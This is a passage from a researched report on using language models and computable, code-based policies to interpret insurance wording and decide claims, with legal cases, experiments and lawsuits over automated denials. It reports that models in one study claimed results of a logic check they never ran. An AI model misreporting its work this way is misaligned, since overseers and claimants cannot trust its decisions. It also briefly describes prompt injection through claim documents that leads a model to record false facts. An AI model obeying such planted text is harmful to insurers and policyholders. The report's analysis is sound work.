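Under this rule, a policyholder still can't win with a strained reading, and a definition in the policy may remove the doubt. The rule also has less force when the insurer didn't choose the words, as with Michigan's statutory age limit. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes a federal crop insurance case, *M&T Farms*, in which the court found the term "farming activity" ambiguous and then deferred to the government crop insurance corporation's reading. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that an ambiguous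 commercial contract should have the meaning that best fits business common sense, which may not be the policyholder's. Consumers there have more protection because a statute gives them the most favourable reading.

### One clause, two methods

Suppose a holder of the hospital cash policy goes into hospital on 1 May aged 79, turns 80 on 5 May and stays for ten days, at a hypothetical $200 a day. The policy excludes anyone who is 80 or older "at the time of the hospitalization". If that means the day of admission, the insurer owes $2,000. If it means each day in hospital, the insurer owes $800 for the first four days. (New York's statute on age limits might require the full payment anyway, but the example ignores it.)

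A system that looks for the most likely meaning might give the day-by-day reading a probability of 65% and pay $800. Running it 20 times and taking the majority answer wouldn't help. If seven runs favoured the policyholder, they would be outvoted and ignored, even though they are the best sign that the clause is ambiguous. Weighting the two amounts by their probabilities would give $1,220, which isn't the amount due under either reading.

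A court applying contra proferentem would ask whether the policyholder's reading is reasonable. It seems reasonable, because "hospitalization" often means admission to hospital, and an insurer that wanted a daily benefit to stop on a birthday could have said so in the policy. The insurer should therefore pay $2,000, even if the drafter probably meant the benefit to stop then.

A system that picks the most likely reading of ambiguous wording errs only against the policyholder. It underpays or refuses a claim when the policyholder's reading is reasonable but less likely. A better system would list the possible readings, reject the unreasonable ones and apply whichever remaining reading most favours the policyholder. Deciding which readings are reasonable still takes judgment, and courts have not set a percentage for how likely a reading must be.

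### The landscaper and the trampoline

The best-known attempt to use an LLM to interpret a disputed policy term is in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, dug a pit in a family's backyard, built retaining walls with a wooden cap around the edge, and lowered a trampoline into it. A few years later a girl fell and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define.

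Snell's answer on his insurance application defeated his claim even if "landscaping" was ambiguous and read in his favour, so the court didn't need to decide what the word meant. The application had asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. An AI system that received the policy without the application would have missed the decisive text.

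Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the word "landscaping". After many hours of work on it, he had found no single test in dictionaries. From photographs, he felt that the trampoline wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted the feeling. On what he called a lark, he had a clerk consult ChatGPT. Its definition of landscaping was altering an outdoor area "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its answer to a direct question was that installing an in-ground trampoline could be part of that. The answer from Google's Bard was that this depended on how broadly one defined the word, and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

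Such an answer could be very useful in an insurance dispute, although Tamara Bruno, who represents policyholders at the law firm Pillsbury (2025), asked what benefit anyone got from it. If people reasonably use "landscaping" in both a broad and a narrow sense, and the broad one includes the trampoline, contra proferentem favours Snell on that point. ChatGPT's "yes" happened to favour him too, but a model that had settled on the narrow sense would have hidden the ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the related criticism that consulting a model as Newsom did assumes the word has one correct meaning.

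### Can a model show what words ordinarily mean?

Courts generally give the words of a policy their ordinary meaning, and Newsom's main argument for using LLMs is that they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads. LLMs also take context into account. Judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, but they can publish the exact question they gave a model and its answer. Newsom would use models alongside dictionaries. He recommends asking for a word's general meaning, not a verdict on the facts, and trying several wordings of the question and several models.

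Cost is another argument. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, cites litigation over whether "flood" in an exclusion included water damage caused by human negligence. Both sides could afford a long court case because tens of billions of dollars depended on the word, but someone disputing a four-day hospital benefit can't afford one.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that the method is not ready for judges. Small changes to the question or the software can reverse the answer, and even a consistent answer may measure the wrong thing. They compare this to finding the sun's temperature by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal; a larger sample would make the result more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the sun. In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro objects that LLMs manipulate symbols without access to their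 meaning, so better reliability can't fix the method.

Catanzaro's objection matters less for claims than for courts. If a model reliably predicted how ordinary customers read a clause, an insurer could use it as a cheap substitute for a survey, however the model works internally. Experiments can test whether models do this.

Judges have used LLMs only cautiously since *Snell*. Newsom used them again later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. He asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required bodily contact or a device. The court, following precedent, still held that the robber had restrained the cashier, and Newsom agreed with the result. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals has also used LLMs, in *Ross v. United States*, though Miller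 (2025) notes in *Extraordinary Meaning* that the court was not specifically interpreting a text.

### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. In each question, they gave the facts and the best arguments for both sides, then asked which party should win. They asked three models every question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

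Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that tiny rounding differences between servers may change the answer when the decision is close. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair gave different weight to the same arguments.

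These percentages would overstate the problem for ordinary claims, because the questions had divided professional judges and a single different answer in 20 counted as instability. The models are also about two years old.

Newer models still vary in their answers to identical requests, as two studies from outside insurance show. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) repeated 396 yes-or-no tests of models' knowledge about communities that span national borders. At zero temperature, 83.6% of the tests gave the same answer all three times. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply rules with exceptions to Korean support conversations. Across three identical requests, the models' consistency ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 on kappa, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most consistent.

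### Changing the question or the model

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on insurance wording. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered in 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some offered lettered options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

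All nine versions produced the same decision in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine versions in just five of the 138 disputes, though at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125. Some versions would confuse people too, such as one that asks whether you disagree that John is not covered. Even without the four most disruptive versions, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

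Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" had little effect. It accounted for 5% of the answers that went against a model's own majority, compared with 21% for asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. *Knowing Is Not Telling* also found little effect, with 99.1% of its stable answers unchanged by the reversal. An insurer that tests only the order of "yes" and "no" will therefore probably overestimate how consistent its system is.

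Purushothama and colleagues also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. The best version of GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83% of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. That is some evidence for Newsom's idea, but GPT-4 was still wrong in about one dispute in six. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, so current systems may well do better.

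Models can also disagree with each other even when each is fairly consistent. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, agreement between models from different companies was 0.55 with Korean instructions and 0.71 with English ones. These figures rose to 0.64 and 0.78 when the models wrote out their reasons first. The models differed most visibly when a customer described the facts of an exception indirectly, with the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranging from 43% to 92% across models. A claimant might similarly write "the hospital rang you" without saying that the insurer already knew about the admission. A model that reads this literally could miss the exception for late notice and refuse the claim.

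### Repeating an answer, being right and showing doubt

In the experiment with split appeals, Claude 3.5 changed its answers on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o did, but it was no more accurate. Claude agreed with the real court 52.89% of the time and GPT-4o did so 53.88% of the time, both only slightly better than a coin toss.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) shows the same thing with contracts. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, answered 30 questions three times in each of four request formats. It repeated its answers when the format stayed the same, but its accuracy ranged from 67% to 83% between formats. It gave the same answer to 20 of the questions in all twelve attempts, and four of those answers were wrong.

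Running the same claim several times exposes random errors, but a misreading can recur in every run. A model that always treats an exclusion for police work as an exclusion for police officers will refuse the bitten officer's claim each time. Setting the temperature to zero can also hide uncertainty. If a model gives "covered" a probability of 49% and "not covered" 51%, 20 runs at zero temperature will in principle produce 20 refusals. At a higher temperature the answers would vary, even though the model's reading of the clause had not changed.

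*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a model can become more consistent when asked the same question repeatedly, while becoming more sensitive to how the question is worded. An insurer needs to test both, and to check accuracy separately.

Scher tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could recognise ambiguity. For each of eight recent federal appeals, he gave the model 100 paraphrases of the disputed question and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In four of the eight cases, the model agreed with the court about whether the text was ambiguous. In the crop insurance case, it averaged 98% confidence in one reading of a term the court found ambiguous.

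Even the four matches make the model look better than it was. In one, about estate tax, the court and the model both found the text clear but chose opposite meanings. In another, about Amazon workers' pay, the model's average of 66 looked like reasonable uncertainty, but its answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100 depending on the phrasing.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve this. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models' stated confidence tends to be too high and may imitate how people write about certainty. A single percentage also mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording, which have different legal consequences. An insurer can find out when a patient entered hospital. But if the doubt is about what "at the time of the hospitalization" means, investigating the patient further won't help, and the policyholder's reading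 should usually prevail. *LegalBench* (2023), an older set of legal tests, had a more suitable format for doubt about wording, because its insurance task allowed the answer "unclear" and used disagreement between human readers as a sign of ambiguity.

A thorough explanation also doesn't justify confidence in a model's decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found almost no correlation between how comprehensive a model's reasoning was and whether it correctly predicted the court's decision. LLMs that graded the reasoning agreed with each other but not with human graders. If an insurer uses a second model to approve the first one's explanation, that approval may therefore provide little assurance.

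Consistency still matters legally, because customers with the same contract and the same facts have the same rights. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his job for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. An insurer that pays one claim and refuses an identical one will struggle to justify the refusal, and in New York may breach the ban on unfair discrimination within a class of customers. The policyholder could also use the insurer's records. If they show that the insurer's own system read a clause in the customer's favour in seven runs out of 20, it is harder to argue that no reasonable person would read it that way. In Alabama, relying on an ambiguous clause to refuse a claim can support a lawsuit for bad faith, though the policyholder must also prove a breach of contract and the standard is high.

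### Do chatbots lean towards "may be excluded"?

The law firm McGuireWoods warns policyholders that a chatbot faced with unsettled law or unclear wording is more likely to warn that "coverage may be excluded" than to assure them they are covered. The firm argues that this happens because training material emphasises general rules over the exceptions that help policyholders. The explanation is plausible, but the firm does not measure this tendency, and it sells the legal advice it recommends instead of chatbots.

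The experiment by Purushothama and colleagues allows a rough check. The table shows how the 138 disputes came out when the question was whether the person was covered, yes or no.

| Who answered | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 84 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 75 | 63 |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | 59 | 79 |
| Llama 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0 | 138 |
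| Gemma 7B, trained to follow instructions | 131 | 7 |

GPT-4 leaned slightly more towards refusing claims than people did, and the larger Llama model leaned further. Gemma approved nearly everything. The smaller Llama refused every claim, so its answers almost certainly didn't depend on the wording. GPT-4 also made errors in the policyholder's favour. In one example, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. The policy covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did.

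The tests in the last section suggest that models lean towards approval. GPT-5.1 wrongly approved invalid claims far more often than it wrongly denied valid ones, and models deciding on Korean cancer drugs mostly assumed that missing facts were favourable. ChatGPT's answer on the trampoline also favoured the policyholder, so there is little support here for a general lean towards exclusion.

But the models in these tests had to make a decision, while McGuireWoods describes cautious advice to someone who may have pasted in only part of a policy. A fair test would give current chatbots clauses that courts have found ambiguous, ask for advice as a customer would, and count how often the replies discourage the customer from claiming.

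## Does translating the policy into code make decisions reliable?

If an insurer translates a policy into program code, a computer will apply the code the same way to every claim. That removes the random variation described in the last section, but a decision can still be wrong if the translation or the facts entered are wrong. A policy in this form is called a computable policy. Lawyers also use the term "computable contract", which Ma, Careme and Carlson (2024) define in *Comparative Perspectives on Deploying Computable Contracts* as contract terms represented "in a form executable by computers".

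### The hospital cash policy as a program

Many computable policies use logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and of rules with the form "conclusion if conditions". Here is a shortened version of the hospital cash policy in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

```
covered(Claim) :-
    policy_in_effect(Claim),
    sickness_or_accidental_injury(Claim),
    not(excluded(Claim)).

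excluded(Claim) :- arose_from(Claim, skydiving).
excluded(Claim) :- arose_from(Claim, military_service).
excluded(Claim) :- arose_from(Claim, firefighting).
excluded(Claim) :- arose_from(Claim, police_service).
excluded(Claim) :- age_at_hospitalization(Claim, Age), Age >= 80.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Rules with the same conclusion work as "or", so any one of the five exclusions is enough. The code restates the earlier coverage formula in another notation, and it has no exceptions because the policy has none. A full version would need more rules to work out whether the policy was in effect, including rules for the two wellness deadlines.

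Suppose the police officer in Query 9, whose son bit them on the ankle, is 45. The claim becomes four facts:

```
policy_in_effect(ankle).
sickness_or_accidental_injury(ankle).
arose_from(ankle, bite_by_son).
age_at_hospitalization(ankle, 45).
```

To test whether "covered(ankle)" is true, the computer checks the three conditions in order. The first two are among the facts, and for the third it tries each exclusion. A bite by a son matches none of the four activities, and the age, 45, is below 80, so the computer can't prove that the claim is excluded. Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so the claim is covered. If whoever prepared the facts had wrongly entered "police_service" as the cause, the program would have refused the claim just as consistently.

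Because the program treats unproved statements as false, it pays a claim if nothing in the file shows that an exclusion applies, and refuses it if nothing shows a sickness or injury. That roughly matches the burden of proof in most courts. But the program has no way to request a missing document, and it would need extra rules to distinguish "no" from "unknown".

### Three tasks and one guarantee

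To decide a claim this way, a person or an LLM translates the policy into code once and extracts the facts from each claim file. A computer then runs the code on those facts. Its answer is guaranteed to follow logically from the coded rules and the extracted facts, and to be the same every time. The first two steps have no such guarantee, and an LLM can make mistakes in both.

The guarantee holds only if the computer actually runs the rules. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into formal logic. They ran the translations through Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, and compared its results with the answers the models gave when told to run the check themselves. All five models sometimes reported an answer without running the check, and that answer could contradict Z3's result. An insurer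 that asks a chatbot to "apply the code" may therefore get another guess with a formal-looking explanation.

### Nine questions, ten trials

Kant and colleagues tested this approach on the hospital cash policy in February 2025. The models are long out of date, but the experiment separates the tasks unusually clearly. Seven models first answered the nine questions directly, then wrote their own Prolog versions of the policy and of each claim. Both tests had ten trials. In a third test, four models wrote five versions each, using an expert's list of the facts that every claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospitalization.

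The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Asked directly | Writing code unaided | Writing code with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (o1 in the last test) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.73 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Mistral Large | 0.78 | 0.50 | Not tested |
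| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.78 | 0.41 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 1.00 |

Six of the seven models did worse when they wrote code unaided. Besides DeepSeek-R1's error of joining exclusions with "and", Kant and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's code sometimes passed the claim date to the rule that expected the claimant's age. Dates were relative to the start of the policy, so if the program counted in months, an 84-year-old hospitalized in month five would count as five years old and receive a benefit. If it counted in days, it would refuse everybody from the eightieth day onwards. Across trials, GPT-4o got between one and eight of the nine answers right. Many of the programs would not run, so the researchers had to work out by hand what they implied.

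With the list of facts, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini answered every question correctly in all five versions. One of DeepSeek-R1's programs failed because of an unclosed parenthesis, and another got some answers wrong. The perfect scores measure only how well the models encoded the policy, because the researchers supplied the nine claims as ready-made Prolog queries. Whoever translated Query 9 had presumably already decided that police work did not cause the bite, which most models had got wrong when reading the text.

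Kant and colleagues say in one passage that o1-preview, when asked directly, answered Query 9 correctly nine times out of ten, and in a later passage that it consistently failed. The first claim must be right. The model also missed Query 5, about the punch, nine times out of ten, so if it had always missed Query 9 too, it could not have scored above 0.79.

### A fertility rule with two age boundaries

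The harder test used two parts of the Stanford student health plan, one on assisted reproduction and one on infertility treatment more generally. The models had to write code that fitted into a larger program, using supporting rules that an expert had already written. On 20 test cases from that program, o1 averaged 0.95 for assisted reproduction and 0.87 for infertility treatment. The other three models scored between 0.37 and 0.72.

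The rule on follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH) mentioned earlier shows what went wrong. It has one age boundary at 39 and another at 40.

| Age | Date of the latest test | FSH level needed to use her own eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 39 | No limit | Below 19 in the latest test |
| 39 | Within the last six months | Below 19 in the latest test |
| 40 or over | Within the last six months | Below 19 in all earlier unmedicated tests |

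GPT-4o's first attempt at the code included only the age boundary at 40. It applied the right limits to the hormone level but never checked the date of a test. A woman of 39 whose only test was eight months old, with a level of 12, would qualify under this code but not under the plan. The first attempt by o1 had separate branches for women under 39, women of 39, and women of 40 or over, and it checked the dates correctly.

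GPT-4o's missing boundary is more dangerous than DeepSeek-R1's missing parenthesis. The missing parenthesis is a syntax error that stops the program, so somebody has to fix it, but a program with a missing boundary keeps running and gives correct answers for most patients.

The expert's code also interprets the plan in a way that a reader might dispute. The plan requires a level below 19 "in all prior tests" for women of 40 and over, but the supporting rule collects only tests taken since the patient turned 40. Suppose a woman of 41 had a level of 22 at 38 and has been below 19 ever since. The plan's wording appears to stop her using her own eggs, but the code allows it. The expert may have had a good reason, perhaps in the insurer's clinical guidelines. The models had to use the supporting rules they were given, so even perfect code from o1 would have included the same interpretation.

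### Insurance Analyst, AXA and InsurLE

CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, built the larger program, Insurance Analyst, to let students check what their health plan covers. According to Ma and colleagues, the first version contained the plan's general conditions and exclusions but encoded only a few benefits in full, including flu and Covid vaccines and infertility treatment. Even one plan required encoding many documents outside the policy, and encoding hundreds of policies would have taken too much human labour. The campus health centre worried about being held responsible if the system misinformed students, so CodeX launched it separately as a research project.

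The French insurer AXA has used computable policies on a much larger scale. By late 2024, its assistance business was using them to check coverage for car and home assistance products with about 1.5 million claims a year, and for more than 3,000 variants of travel insurance. AXA Switzerland was using them for another 200,000 claims a year. The software asks questions that depend on earlier answers, then returns a result. Ma and colleagues describe "dramatic improvements in accuracy and consistency" but give no error rates. One of these researchers worked on AXA's system, and the others worked on Stanford's.

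A claims lawyer who can't read Prolog can't easily check whether the code matches the policy. One solution is a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English that people can read and a computer can run. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) describes Logical English, a language of this kind for writing logic programs. InsurLE adapts it to insurance contracts. The age exclusion might then read "a claim is excluded if the claimant's age at the hospitalization is at least 80". A lawyer could check that sentence against the policy, and an insurer could use it as the policy wording.

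Few insurers are close to translating their policies into code. *Increasing the computability of insurance contracts* describes most, and possibly all, commercial policy wordings as single blocks of text, not divided into reusable parts. The restricted grammar also makes some clauses awkward to express and doesn't make vague words clearer.

### Results with newer models

Later studies gave models real policies and had them encode the rules without an expert's list of facts. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) tested this on 600 claims under travel, electronics and dental policies of 20 to 50 pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each policy into logic once, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the facts from each claim, and a theorem prover decided whether the policy covered it. Without human help, this method decided 72.94% of travel claims correctly, compared with 65.88% when Gemini 2.5 Flash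 read the policy and decided the claims directly. The two methods did about equally well on electronics claims, and direct reading did better on dental claims, at 91.5% against 88.64%.

Human correction made a much bigger difference. Peer and Stabinger compared the travel policy with its translation, clause by clause, without looking at the test claims. They added missing clauses, created terms that the code needed, and tightened vague definitions. Each kind of repair raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points, and together they brought it to 87.17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model reading the policy directly, scored 76.50%, and GPT-5 scored 68.75%.

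Peer and Stabinger work for Otera, the company behind the method, and corrected the code themselves. The corrected program still got about one claim in eight wrong, and it would repeat those mistakes every time. They describe the system as immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document. Such instructions can't change the rules, but a claimant could still get the wrong decision by tricking the model into recording a false fact.

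Models that read only the relevant policy passages were more accurate than rules written by AI in a study by Portland State University and Optum, a US health services company. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) checked whether seven health plans covered each of 814 medical procedures. Rules written by GPT-4.1 gave the right answer 87% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered directly, it was right 82% of the time after reading an entire plan and 92% after reading just the relevant passages. Two other models reached 94% with just those passages.

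Running the rules on 11,000 procedures cost $22, compared with at least $4,840 for direct reading. In 73.5% of the errors, the model had left a relevant property of the procedure out of a rule, often because that property came late in a long list. In the remaining 26.5%, the model hadn't written enough rules to cover the case. Pokharel and colleagues intend the system to help human reviewers trace the policy's logic, and leave the coverage decision to those reviewers.

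A life insurance test favoured code more strongly, but the code was almost certain to do better because the answer key came from it. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne encoded ten invented contracts in a formal database and compared its answers to 58 scenarios with those of three models reading the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the database 87.76% of the time, ChatGPT-5.3 72.93% and Gemini 3 65.17%. Claude had also drafted both the contracts and the first version of the database.

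Also, nearly half of the models' errors were answers of "denied" where the answer key had "not applicable". In one scenario, a policyholder wants a loan under a contract with no loan clause, so they get no loan under either label.

### When extraction is easy and when it isn't

Work outside insurance helps explain these mixed results. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 encode several sets of rules, then used four other models to extract the facts. On an airline's baggage fees, three of the four models scored between 94% and 100% with this method. None scored above 38% when calculating the fees directly, but those answers were very short, and the models may have had little room to show their working.

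For income tax, all four models scored exactly 31% with the encoded rules, although one was far smaller than the others. Such different models are unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors, so the code probably limited their scores. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encodings had gaps. Replacing the model that reads the claims would not fix such gaps.

Translating a workplace conduct policy into code gave no consistent advantage. Models scored between 93% and 97% with the code and 95% or 96% without it. The rules were simple, and the difficulty was in judging whether a described situation broke them. In a hospital cash claim, checking an age limit is like checking the weight of a bag, while deciding whether something counts as "arising indirectly out of" police work is more like applying the conduct policy.

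The confidentiality agreements in the study by Wang and colleagues caused a different problem, because lawyers constantly rely on small assumptions that a contract never states. One agreement covered information disclosed in any form, which most readers would take to include spoken information. The logic checker couldn't conclude that without a rule that speech is a form of disclosure. The researchers changed 71 examples from "follows from the contract" to "not established" for reasons like this. In an insurance program, a missing assumption like this could cause a claim to be wrongly denied. If nobody has encoded that a message through a clinic's patient portal counts as "written confirmation", the program will treat the wellness condition as unmet.

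### A commercial rule checker

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a tool that checks a chatbot's answers against written rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, and the software extracts rules and variables from it and produces a report linking each one to its source text. After the customer tests the rules, the software translates each chatbot answer into the same variables and checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. It reports problems but doesn't block answers.

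AWS acknowledges that a result of "valid" covers only what the rules' variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to justify handing in homework late, and the software may accept the excuse if no variable records whether the note is real. Insurers would have the same problem with a forged discharge letter. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers, but that figure does not measure how accurately the software decides claims. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announces tools for improving the rules and cautions that results depend on how well the customer has defined those rules.

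In AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks*, the software encodes a car insurer's manual on which drivers to reject. The manual lists many grounds, including too many accidents and, for drivers aged 75 and over, a missing medical report. One of the extracted rules makes a driver acceptable "if and only if" they have no more than two violations. Taken literally, this rule would accept a 78-year-old with a clean record and no medical report, whom the manual would reject. The demonstration still reaches the right answer because its imaginary driver fails on several grounds. The rule nevertheless needs correcting, and AWS strongly recommends that customers edit the extracted rules.

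### One reading for every claimant

The first objection to computable policies is that a program has to follow one reading of a disputed clause. The code for the hospital cash policy takes a single number for the claimant's age. For the patient who turns 80 in hospital, a programmer has to use either the age on admission or the age on each day, and may pick one without noticing that there was a choice. The program will then apply that reading to everyone in the same position.

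An insurer can encode both readings if it knows that the clause is ambiguous. Some of the baggage rules studied by Nair and colleagues allowed several fees, depending on which bag travelled free. Their software found up to three possible fees and charged the lowest. A claims program could similarly apply contra proferentem by paying the highest benefit among the reasonable readings. To find ambiguities that nobody has noticed, the insurer can have a model translate the same clause several times and compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that this exposed hidden ambiguity in requirements for medical devices. The comparison won't reveal an ambiguity if every translation makes the same assumption.

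The second objection is that a mistake in the code affects every claim to which the faulty rule applies. An LLM that consistently misreads a clause has the same problem, but code is much easier to inspect and repair. Testing the fertility rule on women aged 38, 39 and 40, with old and new test results, will immediately reveal the boundary that GPT-4o missed. A logic checker can also search for any claim that two versions of a program decide differently. If the insurer has kept the facts of its past claims, it can rerun them through the corrected code and pay the people it wrongly refused. Correcting an LLM's instructions is less predictable, because a change meant for one clause may alter how the model reads another.

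These replies don't help much with open terms such as "accidental". The code above has a condition called "sickness_or_accidental_injury" but doesn't define it, so whoever extracts the facts has to decide whether punching oneself in the face counts. A programmer could add a definition, but would have to decide whether "accidental" describes the act or the injury, which the contract leaves open.

Code can at least show when a decision depends on such a term. The theorem prover that Peer and Stabinger used lists the rules and facts behind each approval, and they suggest sending a claim to a person if that list includes certain facts, such as a serious injury. An insurer could do the same for "accidental" or "indirectly" in the hospital cash policy. A claim can also fail because the model did not record an injury as accidental, so the insurer would have to check refusals too.

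## What has happened where insurers automated decisions, and did human review catch the errors?

Three of the largest US health insurers, UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, face proposed class actions over software that allegedly made decisions doctors should have made. Each company says doctors do make those decisions. By September 2026 none of the cases had reached trial, and no court had found that the software wrongly denied anyone care. The best evidence on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors comes from a state unemployment insurance scheme and from studies of doctors and social workers.

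### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many receive it through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan has to decide how long to keep paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has managed this work for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how long the stay will last, how far the patient will recover and what help they will need at home.

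The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict, not a doctor, ended the cover.

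UnitedHealth denies this. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says only these directors can deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on nH Predict. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, made the same point publicly and called the tool a guide for planning care.

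UnitedHealth accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility, although it says the coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgment. Scheduling can affect how many patients lose cover even if no doctor sees the software's estimate. If reviewers wrongly ended cover in 5% of reviews, a patient reviewed three times would face about a 14% risk of wrongly losing cover.

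InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the health news site STAT found internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 19-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to a coordinator's average, one patient could stay longer only if another left sooner. No court has yet decided what the target was or whether it changed any decision.

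In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether the company kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a March ruling on what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over, did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

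The same order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The insurer introduced a new contractor, new reviewers and new software together, so nobody can attribute the whole rise to the software. The rate also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

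### Humana

Humana used naviHealth too, and its policyholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit filed in Kentucky in December 2023. Humana said at the time that only physician medical directors make adverse coverage decisions.

The parties in the case were still exchanging evidence in May 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) records that the plaintiffs were having difficulty getting documents from naviHealth and might have to ask a court in Tennessee to enforce their demand. Humana had demanded documents from former naviHealth employees and from relatives who helped the plaintiffs with their claims. The records of how the software worked may therefore be held by naviHealth, a subsidiary of Humana's largest competitor. Any insurer that buys its claims software from another company could face the same problem when a customer asks how it reached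 a decision.

### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. It compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna doesn't accept that procedure for that diagnosis, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director to refuse.

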